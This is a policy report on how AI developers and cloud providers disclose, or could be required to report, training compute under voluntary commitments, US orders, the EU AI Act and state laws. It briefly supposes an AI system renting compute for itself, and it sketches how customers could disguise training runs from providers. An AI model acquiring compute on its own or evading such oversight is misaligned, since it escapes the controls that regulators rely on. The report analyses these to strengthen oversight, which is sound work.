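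Some scores are too generous. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images. All 16 companies got credit for reporting what their models can do, which any company selling a product would do anyway. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the commitments had changed any company's behaviour.

Elsewhere the scores may be too harsh. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, but the companies had promised to publish evidence only under commitment 6. A developer that briefed officials confidentially every month would have scored the same as one that told them nothing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because both had announced agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models.

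This limitation matters a great deal for compute because the most useful reports would be confidential, and the study can't show whether any company has privately given a government its figures. The study also has no item on compute, because its items come from the commitments, which don't mention it, so a company could have scored 100% without disclosing how much compute it used.

Public reports have also become less dependable since then. Readers would normally look for a compute figure in a model's technical report or its model card, a document describing the model's properties and limits. Stanford University (2025) notes that Google was late in publishing both for Gemini 2.5, and that British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments. Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4.

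### Who publishes a compute figure?

The most systematic evidence on this comes from Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They scored 13 companies on 100 items of public information about each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Nine items concern compute:

- the compute used in the final training run
- the compute used to build the model, including experiments
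- how long the final run took
- the type and number of chips
- who provided the computing capacity
- electricity used
- carbon emitted
- water used
- how the company divides its compute among teams

The companies met 26% of these on average. The table shows the results next to the scores for the 2023 commitments, where a company has both.

| Developer and model | Compute items met (Wan and colleagues) | 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) |
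|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0% | 83% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0% | 80% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 11% | 77% |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 11% | 67% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 22% | 67% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 53% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 100% | did not sign |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 44% | did not sign |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 22% | did not sign |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 11% | did not sign |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 11% | did not sign |
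| Midjourney, V7 | 0% | did not sign |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 0% | did not sign |

Among the six companies with both scores, the two rankings are almost exactly reversed. Six companies are too few to prove much, and the two studies cover different periods. Still, a good record on the 2023 commitments is no reason to expect a company to disclose its training compute. A plausible explanation is that the leading developers have the staff to write safety policies but also the most to lose by revealing how they train their models.

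Only IBM and Writer, which both sell AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used for their final training runs. Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI each got credit for only one item, disclosing who provided the computing capacity, and in each case the provider was the company itself. OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for none.

DeepSeek is a partial exception. It got no credit for reporting a compute total, but it published the inputs needed to calculate one for DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on. Those inputs are more useful to a regulator than a total alone, because the regulator could check the arithmetic.

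The available figures are for fairly small models. IBM told the researchers that the final pre-training run for its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $2 million, out of $10 million for the whole project. The company Writer put its compute cost at about $6 million. If an hour on an H100 chip costs $2 and the chips run at 40% utilisation, $2 million buys about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP and $6 million about 4.3 × 10^24, both well under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Wan and colleagues also point out that the developers of the models that used the most compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, disclose the least.

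Some companies have also begun to disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its model, along with its electricity use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it reported none of these. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to file a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined.

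The average score across all 100 items fell from 58 to 41 in the same year, but the two scores are hard to compare because the researchers had rewritten most of the items, made several of them harder, and left only nine unchanged. The fall in participation and AI21's silence are better evidence that companies have become less open.

A company may have changed its practice since May 2025, but most compute figures for the largest models in 2026 still come from outsiders, such as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and the rough guess for Anthropic's Mythos.

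### Why keep one number secret?

The usual reason for not disclosing training compute is that rivals would learn what the model cost. Belfield accepts that compute is commercially sensitive for this reason, and because it gives a rough indication of how good the model will be. For example, a rival who read that a model took 10^26 FLOP to train could assume H100 chips at 40% utilisation, which gives about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $140 million.

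A compute total reveals much less about method, because a model with twice the parameters and half the tokens has the same total. The split between pre-training and reinforcement learning reveals more, since it shows rivals where the developer expects the next gains. Companies sometimes disclose it anyway. xAI volunteered that it had increased reinforcement learning compute tenfold for Grok 4, presumably because it made the model look impressive.

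The commercial objection also depends on timing and on what rivals already know. Outsiders can often make a rough estimate of a model's training compute from its test scores, and a rival with its own training runs to compare can probably do better. For such a model, rivals would learn little from a total published after release. They would learn more about OpenAI's o1 and o3, for which Epoch AI gives no estimate. If a developer published a figure before training, competitors would learn about the product months before its launch.

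These are all arguments against publishing, and they are much weaker against a confidential report to a government, where the remaining worries are leaks and spies. A developer might also have a less respectable reason to avoid confidential reporting. Where legal duties begin at a compute threshold, reporting a figure settles whether the developer is above it, so a developer that has never reported one keeps some room to argue that it isn't.

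The effort of reporting is not a good excuse for failing to do it. Belfield points out that a company planning a frontier training run must already know when, where and how it will happen, so reporting would add only a tiny fraction to the run's cost. A fairer complaint is that there are too many overlapping promises. Hersey reports that Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the AI company Silo AI, told the 2025 Paris summit that voluntary commitments were adding more complexity for developers.

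### Why give it?

Customers are one reason some developers disclose more than others. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know more about a model than consumers do, because a company that builds a product on somebody else's model takes on some of its risks. The three most open developers in their index all sell mainly to businesses. But Amazon, which they also class as selling mainly to businesses, met only one of the nine compute items, so customer pressure can't be very strong.

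A company might also make a promise to gain the trust of governments, or in the hope of heading off a stricter law. The signatories of the 2026 Accord said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law. But a company gets most of this benefit on the day it signs, before anyone can check whether it has kept its promise. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

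Reporting compute also has a free-rider problem. A developer that publishes its compute bears the whole commercial cost, but the rest of the industry shares in the trust it earns, so each developer would rather someone else went first. This may be why Wan and colleagues found the big US developers clustered in the middle of their overall ranking. The developers seem to want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. The free-rider problem is a reason for all the large developers to promise to start reporting on the same day.

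Encouragement to publish has been weak. Even the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, only encourages them to consider making their documentation public.

### A promise that someone could test

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a precise goal and the evidence that would count as meeting it, apply to a particular kind of company, and allow the public to check the result. For a developer's training compute, a promise along those lines might read:

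> We will report the training compute of every model we expect to use 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP or more. We will count it following the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for the 10^25 threshold, and list pre-training, post-training and synthetic data separately. We will send our estimate to [a named government office] at least 30 days before training starts, and the final figure within 30 days after training ends, whether or not we release the model. If our estimate rises by more than 30% during training, we will correct it within a week. Every January, we will publish the number of models we reported the previous year, and our external auditor will publish an opinion on whether that number is complete. We will not release a model until we have filed its report. If we miss a deadline, we will say so publicly within 14 days.

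The threshold of 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP follows from the Commission's 30% tolerance. A developer whose model actually took 10^25 FLOP could report as little as 7.7 × 10^24 and still be within the margin, so a slightly lower threshold catches that model. The threshold also replaces phrases like "more powerful", which developers can interpret, with a number they have to calculate.

The European Commission's rules for counting training compute have gaps on published synthetic data and distillation, but they cover more cases than the Frontier Model Forum's recommendations, and a developer that sells in the EU has to know them anyway. Reporting post-training and synthetic data on separate lines would let officials see how much of the total depends on these disputed items.

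The government would get the figures, and the public would get only a count of the models reported. The count would tell rivals little, but it would still be useful. If a company reported three models and outsiders knew of five that almost certainly crossed the reporting threshold, a journalist could ask about the discrepancy. Naming the office that receives the reports also matters, because nobody can ask unnamed "trusted actors" whether a report arrived.

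If a training run lasts a little over 100 days, a report 30 days before it starts gives officials more than four months' notice before the model is finished. The words "whether or not we release the model" cover models a company keeps for its own use, which a review before public release would miss.

A voluntary promise can't include a fine, so the company has to put something of its own at stake. The obvious choice is to promise not to release a model until it has filed the report. Filing takes a day, so this condition would delay only a developer that hadn't counted its training compute. It wouldn't affect models that the company never releases, and for those the promise relies on the auditor. The company could also withdraw the whole promise, but it would have to do so publicly.

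Such a promise is most likely to fail because of how it is worded. If the companies' lawyers changed "we will send" to "we aim to share, as appropriate", most readers would see little difference, but nobody could show that a company had broken the promise.

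## What does the law require developers to report?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to record how much compute they used to train a model and to give regulators the figure on request. California and New York have laws that apply above 10^26 FLOP of training compute, but neither requires developers to report the amount they used. In 2024 the US federal government required some developers to report their training plans, under an executive order that used compute mainly to decide who had to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

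### The American order of 2023

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require two kinds of report.

Companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" had to report their training activities and plans, who owned and held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team (adversarial) tests. The order defined such a model as a broadly useful one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping a non-expert build a biological weapon.

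Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This duty also applied to cloud providers that trained no models themselves. A separate part of section 4.2 dealt with cloud providers' foreign customers.

Nobody can tell before training whether a model will meet a definition based on dangerous abilities, so the order also set numerical thresholds, which applied until the Commerce Department chose its own:

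- for models, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training
- for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations
- for clusters, a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second, with the machines in one data center and linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second

A cluster at this threshold could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or 29 days at 40% utilisation. The order didn't specify a number format, so it was unclear how many chips it took to reach the threshold. It takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, but only about 51,000 at their 8-bit peak. The owner of 70,000 H100s could therefore have argued that its cluster was above or below the threshold.

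The order's list of what model developers had to report did not include training compute. A company that reported a planned run revealed that it expected to use more than 10^26 operations, but not whether the run would be just above that threshold or ten times larger. The cluster report did include the hardware's computing power, but an official who knew a cluster's top speed would still not know how long any one model had trained on it.

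### A defence law from 1950

The government's authority came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that allows the president to prepare American industry to support national defence. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, including for studies of what US industry can do.

In its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department begins its legal argument by noting that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software already use AI. It argues that if defence suppliers are going to depend on the most capable models, the government needs to know how many US companies can build them and whether it should step in to stimulate development. The government also needs to know whether the models are reliable enough for military use, whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them, and what an enemy might do with similar ones.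 Under this argument, safety test results count as information about the quality of a defence supply.

Some critics thought this went beyond what the law allows. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, called the proposed rule an abuse of the Act and wanted the department to withdraw it. In a January 2025 brief, the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, argued that the Act has a limited scope and that earlier presidents had used it for tangible supply and production crises.

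The objection is weaker against a survey of who is training large models and on what hardware, which closely resembles the industry studies that section 705 mentions. It is stronger against quarterly questions, with no end date, about the safety tests of commercial chatbots, which look more like regulation. No court had to decide the issue. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, concluded from the public comments that a lawsuit was unlikely and that the reporting duty would last unless the next administration scrapped it.

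### What companies filed

On 26 January 2024, without waiting for a final rule, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said it required companies to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model", according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*.

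The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), a fact sheet from the order's first anniversary, states that companies had notified the Department of Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. The department made the same statement in almost the same words, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Both come from an administration advertising its own achievements, and neither names a company or gives the number of reports or a compute total.

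A letter from SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, describes some of the survey's questions. In it, SIIA asks the department to refine its questions about benchmark scores, the role of outside evaluators, and whether a company would "pause" development. These questions are about safety practice. The public record doesn't show whether the survey also included a question about FLOP.

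### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed making the one-off survey a quarterly requirement. The rule would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It would have applied to universities as well as companies. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies.

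The threshold for a training run stayed at 10^26 operations. For clusters, BIS raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines sit in one data center. It also specified that a cluster's top computing speed should exclude "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Chip makers use this shortcut to advertise double the speed. BIS still didn't specify which number format to use.

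A report would have had two stages. The company would first send BIS a short email about any qualifying run or cluster it had planned for the next six months. These emails would be due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. In each of the seven quarters after a report, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that.

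The questions had to cover the topics in Biden's order: training plans, weights, red-team results and other matters of safety or national security. BIS could also have asked about other topics, such as expected FLOP, but the rule didn't require it to. The rule didn't list a cluster's location and computing power among the compulsory topics, although the order had required reporting of both.

How much warning BIS received of a training run would have depended on the run's timing relative to the quarterly deadlines. A company that knew in early April about a run starting on 14 October would have reported it six months ahead. But if the company decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 June, its next email would be due on 15 July, six weeks into training. Even if BIS sent its questions the same day, the answers could arrive as late as 14 August, when a 100-day run would be about three-quarters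 finished. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended extra reports outside the quarterly schedule for sudden developments like this.

### What commenters objected to

Industry groups mostly accepted that the government could ask for reports but argued about how often. CCIA, in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the largest US business lobby, wanted annual reports.

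All three thought BIS had underestimated the work. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours a year across all the companies, or 333 hours each if there are 15. The Chamber described 333 as BIS's maximum for each company, but it is the minimum, because the same total split among five companies would be 1,000 hours each. The Chamber's more useful point was that a report would involve many teams, from the engineers who run the clusters to the staff who forecast how much compute customers will want.

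Even if the true burden were ten times BIS's estimate, or 3,330 hours, and each hour cost $200, the total would be only about $670,000 a year, compared with roughly $140 million for a single training run at the threshold. SIIA's worry about start-ups is also hard to believe at this threshold, since a start-up that can afford such a run can afford the paperwork.

The objection about security was much stronger. BIS wanted companies to send their notifications to an ordinary email address. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment would not protect it from an intruder in the inbox if the password arrived there in a second email, and suggested a secure government portal instead. Section 705 already forbade officials to disclose the information unless the president decided that secrecy would harm national defence, but this did not protect it from hackers. The trade groups also wanted BIS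 to state explicitly that the public could not obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests.

CCIA and SIIA also asked for a standard way to count training compute. The proposed rule gave only a few instructions. It counted one multiplication followed by one addition as two operations, and it defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It didn't address discarded runs or synthetic data. Both groups recommended the Frontier Model Forum's method, which would have made reports more consistent but also doesn't address synthetic data.

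The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, rejected compute thresholds altogether and wanted BIS to select models by performance. But a rule based on performance couldn't have given notice of a planned run. The center also argued that open-source projects often have no clear owner who could report. Some are run by informal groups of volunteers, but such groups rarely have $140 million to spend on a training run.

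Other commenters wanted the rule to go further. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed a confidential reporting channel for employees and a registry of chips to track large concentrations of hardware (Chaudhry, 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for*). IAPS also wanted employees and third parties to be able to report voluntarily. Both ideas would have given BIS information to compare with a company's own account, which the proposed rule did not provide.

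### Revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. BIS had not issued a final rule by then, so the quarterly reporting requirement never took effect.

The scheme was revoked before it could work as intended. BIS had acknowledged that the threshold of 10^26 operations was above "all or virtually all models in use". Grok 3, probably the first model to pass it, came out a month after the revocation. The reports companies filed in 2024 therefore probably concerned plans, clusters and models below the threshold.

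The federal government has since addressed the subject again but has not restored the reporting duty. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026) set up a voluntary examination of leading models before release, which developers can legally decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order. But according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), Trump's order explicitly prohibits licensing or any requirement for approval before release.

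### The European AI Act, step by step

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the companies are based. Developers of nearly all such models must keep a record of training compute, and developers of the largest must also notify the European Commission without waiting for a request.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for each model and keep it up to date. Under an annex to the Act, the documentation must include the computational resources used for training (such as the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The duty therefore reaches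 models trained with about a hundredth of the compute at which the Act treats a model as most risky. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is in that riskiest class.

The riskiest class under the EU AI Act is models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law. It can also designate a model trained with less compute on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of business users, so it can include a small reasoning model that is unusually capable.

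Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. The second trigger matters most because a developer can estimate its total compute before training ends. If a developer plans a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks begin when it knows the plan will go ahead, possibly months before the launch. If it plans to stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds more reinforcement learning, the two weeks begin when it knows that the extra training will take the model over the threshold.

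The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. A developer that notifies because of the model's training compute will in practice have to give an estimate of that compute.

The developer can argue against the presumption by submitting evidence with its notification that, exceptionally, the model does not pose systemic risks despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk class, and its developer must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties make passing 10^25 FLOP far more expensive than the notification alone, so a developer close to the threshold has a reason to prefer the lower of two defensible compute totals.

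Developers must provide the documentation, including the compute figure, only when the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or a national authority asks for it. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Companies that build products on the model receive different documents, for which the Act doesn't require a compute figure. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so the public can learn that a model is in this class, but not necessarily how much compute it took.

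The Act is less clear about models that a company never releases. Its preamble excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, but also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The American proposal was simpler on this point because the training run itself triggered the report.

### A voluntary code for a binding law

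Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, but the duties it covers are compulsory, unlike the voluntary commitments made at the White House and in Seoul. The Code sets out one way to fulfil these duties, and signatories can point to it to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign have to convince the Commission by other means.

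The Code expands the Act's one-line requirement on compute into a form. Signatories record the training compute, how they measured or estimated it, the training time and the energy used. They update the form when the model changes and keep old versions for ten years.

Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which doesn't contain the form. Both companies must still record their training compute, because the Act requires it. They can use another format, but they have to give the AI Office the figure if it asks.

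### What the Commission can do about a missing number

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine anybody for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to fix a problem, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

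Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied in response to a request, including a false compute figure, even if the model is harmless. Under the US Defense Production Act, the maximum penalty for deliberately ignoring a demand for information is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

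No case about a compute figure seems to have become public in the first two months. That is too short a time to conclude much, and the public might never learn of a confidential request that a developer answered properly.

### State laws that only use the threshold

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the law covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to exceed the threshold. A developer that releases a frontier model must publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services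 a summary of the risks from internal use of their models. None of these documents has to include the training compute.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies from the same threshold. It also focuses on safety frameworks and incidents, and doesn't require developers to report a compute figure either. Developers will have to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

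Under SB 53, the developer decides whether its model is above 10^26 FLOP, and the state receives no figure that would let it check. A dispute would probably depend on how compute is counted, such as whether the total includes compute used to generate synthetic data. The EU has at least tried to answer these questions. A developer that publishes a report and states that SB 53 requires it does indirectly tell the public that the model took more than 10^26 FLOP.

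| | EU AI Act | US proposed rule, 2024 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP to notify; about 10^23 to keep a record | 10^26 operations, or a cluster of 10^20 per second | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Compute figure required? | Yes | Not explicitly for training runs | No | No |
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | US persons with such a run or cluster, or plans for one | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers |
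| To whom | Commission; national authorities on request | Commerce Department | Public and Office of Emergency Services | Public and a state oversight office |
| When | Notification within two weeks; record on request | Quarterly, with answers to questions in 30 days | At release; most incidents within 15 days | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Published? | A list of models, without compute figures | No | Safety frameworks and release reports | Safety frameworks |
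| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Status | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Never final; underlying order revoked January 2025 | In force | Takes effect January 2027 |

A large developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it in Europe and the United States has to notify the European Commission, but the model is below the thresholds in California and New York. If further reinforcement learning raises the total to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, California's duties also apply, and New York's will apply from January 2027. The Commission can then demand the new figure, while state officials have to rely on the developer to tell them that their laws apply.

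## What could a cloud provider report about its customers?

A cloud provider could report who rents its AI chips, how many chips they use and for how long. From this it can calculate an upper limit on a customer's training compute. It can often guess whether a job is training or inference, but it normally can't see the model or the data. In January 2024 the US government proposed requiring providers to report foreign customers that train large models, but the rule was still not final in May 2026.

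### Checks borrowed from banking

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies renting out large amounts of AI computing power should carry out know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. The proposal was partly a response to a gap in US export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals, arguing that a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be recalled.

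The model for this kind of reporting is banking. American banks have to identify their customers and, for companies, the owners. They also have to look more closely at risky customers and report suspicious activity to an office of the US Treasury. From 1972 to 1985, regulators didn't enforce the reporting requirements and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring. Compliance cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022.

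Egan and Heim expect a much lighter burden for cloud providers because providers would check very few customers. They suggest starting the checks at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 14 million hours on H100 chips at 40% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost a customer about $28 million.

Customers usually negotiate orders of this size with a sales team, so the provider can check these customers before they start. For a customer whose use grows gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would cut off a customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks.

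The customer would have to supply its registration documents, the names of its directors, and details of anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it. It would also explain in general terms what it wanted the compute for and, where relevant, who else it would rent the compute to. The provider would check the answers against government registers and watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose. These checks might also stop an AI system from renting compute for itself, since every customer would have to be a legitimate legal entity.

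Providers would report to the government only customers that fit an official "high-risk" profile, for example because they are on a US sanctions list, have strong ties to a country of concern or can't explain their funding. A request for far more compute than today's leading models need could also fit the profile. Everything else would stay in the provider's files. The proposal would help officials find suspicious customers, but it would not give them a full list of large training runs. For example, they might never hear about a well-known American developer training a model of ordinary size for its generation.

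### Four jobs for a provider, and where reporting fits

In 2024, Heim and colleagues, with Egan among them, described four roles that cloud providers could play in regulation:

- **Securing:** protecting models and data with guards, locked buildings, firewalls and up-to-date software.
- **Record keeping:** storing information about customers and the computing power they use, much of which providers already collect for billing.
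- **Verifying:** actively checking a customer's identity and whether its use of the chips matches what it has told the provider or a regulator.
- **Enforcing:** limiting or cutting off a customer that breaks the rules.

Heim and colleagues treat reporting as related to these roles but separate. A provider can keep detailed records for years and hand them over only when an official with legal authority asks. A law can also require the provider to report without being asked, which they think may be appropriate for large training runs.

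If a customer says it is training several small models, none of them above a reporting threshold, the provider can compare that claim with the customer's actual compute use and tell the regulator if the two don't match. The provider could also withhold the chips for a very large run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

To protect privacy, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would be enough to catch rule-breakers, but it would not help a government count large training runs, because honest developers would never appear in the reports and officials can't ask for records about a customer they don't know exists. To make that count possible, providers have to report every customer above a certain size.

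### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers already collect much of the information they would need. The table lists the main kinds of information.

| What the provider can observe | What it suggests | How easily a customer could disguise it |
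|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Fairly easily, with false details or a shell company |
| Type and number of chips, and the links between them | Whether a large training run is possible | Hardly at all |
| Chip-hours | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Electricity used | How hard the chips are working | With a substantial loss of efficiency |
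| Traffic between servers | Which chips are working on the same job | With a possibly substantial loss of efficiency |
| Counters inside the chips | How many operations they performed, and in which number format | With a moderate loss of efficiency |

The chips' internal counters would give the best count of operations, but they are the hardest for a provider to use. Collecting this much detail on one customer would be unusual, and the provider would have to explain it clearly in its terms of service. Some customers rent "bare metal", a whole machine on which they control all the software. The provider can't easily read the counters on these machines, but it still controls the network and can measure electricity use.

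Providers generally can't inspect a customer's code, training data or model, and many design their services to prevent it. A provider therefore can't tell from its usual records whether a developer is training a chatbot or a model of DNA. The difference matters for rules like the revoked 2023 US executive order, which set a much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

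### Training or inference?

A large pre-training run looks fairly distinctive from the outside. According to Heim and colleagues, such a run in 2024 would probably use tens of thousands of chips with very fast links between them. The chips would work at a nearly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. During inference, the load on the chips typically varies.

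The study that Heim and colleagues cite is weak evidence that software can reliably tell training from inference. Its program identified which of ten types of model a job used, with 95% accuracy on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. It did not try to distinguish training from inference. Researchers in this field had also run most of the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, so the jobs were probably more uniform than those of real customers.

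Even a program that identifies training runs with 95% accuracy might not be good enough. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs it must report. If the program is right about 95% of each kind of job, it would find 19 of the 20 training runs but also wrongly flag 49 of the other 980 jobs. Almost three-quarters of the resulting reports would be false alarms.

Heim and colleagues sensibly suggest asking the customer. The provider would first identify the few customers with enough hardware to train a leading model and have them declare what they are doing. It would then use the software to check the declarations and follow up on unclear cases. An honest developer has little reason to mislabel a training run, so most reports would be right even if the software was mediocre.

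The growth of reinforcement learning has probably made classification harder since 2024, because generating the answers a model learns from is itself inference. A developer can run this inference on separate chips with a variable load. If the model is learning to use a search engine or other online tools, the job may also exchange a lot of data with the internet. A provider that looked only for the signs of pre-training could mistake much of this work for a chatbot serving its users.

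A customer could also disguise a run by leaving chips partly idle, using unusual number formats or altering its network traffic, but this is expensive. If disguise made the chips 20% less productive, a $140 million training run would cost $175 million. The extra $35 million would deter most companies from hiding a run just to avoid reporting it, but perhaps not a company that expected the government to stop the run.

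### How large is the job?

A provider can estimate the size of a job by applying the hardware formula to the chip-hours it billed. The result covers everything the customer did on those chips. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use could be two to four times what the training run takes, because developers try out many versions. If a customer's use comes to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the finished model may have taken from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The provider could not tell from this figure alone whether the model had passed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

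Counters in the chips would remove some of the guesswork, because they could show how many operations the chips performed in each number format. Guessing the wrong format was enough to double the hardware estimate for DeepSeek-V3. The counts would still include operations from discarded experiments and calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, so a developer would have to explain which operations belonged to the final model.

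Providers should also record the speed of the customer's cluster. A developer might split a training run between two providers and stay below the threshold with each. Each provider could still notice that the customer had enough chips to reach it within a few months. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations over 90 days at 34% utilisation would take around 60,000 H100s. That seems too high, since about 38,000 would be enough based on the H100's 16-bit peak speed. A regulator that watched only for clusters of at least 60,000 chips could miss smaller ones capable of such a run.

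### What the US government proposed in January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published on 29 January 2024, would require American cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers and report those that train certain large AI models.

The identity checks would apply to foreign customers of any size, including those on free trials. According to the proposal's text in AGORA's database entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), providers would have to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and find out who owns each corporate customer. They would have to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. The rule would not apply to American customers whose owners were all American.

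The second part comes much closer to reporting training compute. A provider would have to file a report within 15 days of a deal that could result in a foreign customer training a covered model, or of learning about one. The report would include:

- the customer's identity, ultimate owner and means of payment
- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- the expected start and end dates
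- the model of AI chip
- how the customer would protect the model's weights, and any serious security breaches in the past four years

This rule would have explicitly required a compute figure, unlike the rule for developers that the same agency proposed in September 2024. If both rules had taken effect as written, the government would have received an estimate of operations for a French company training on American chips, but not necessarily for OpenAI.

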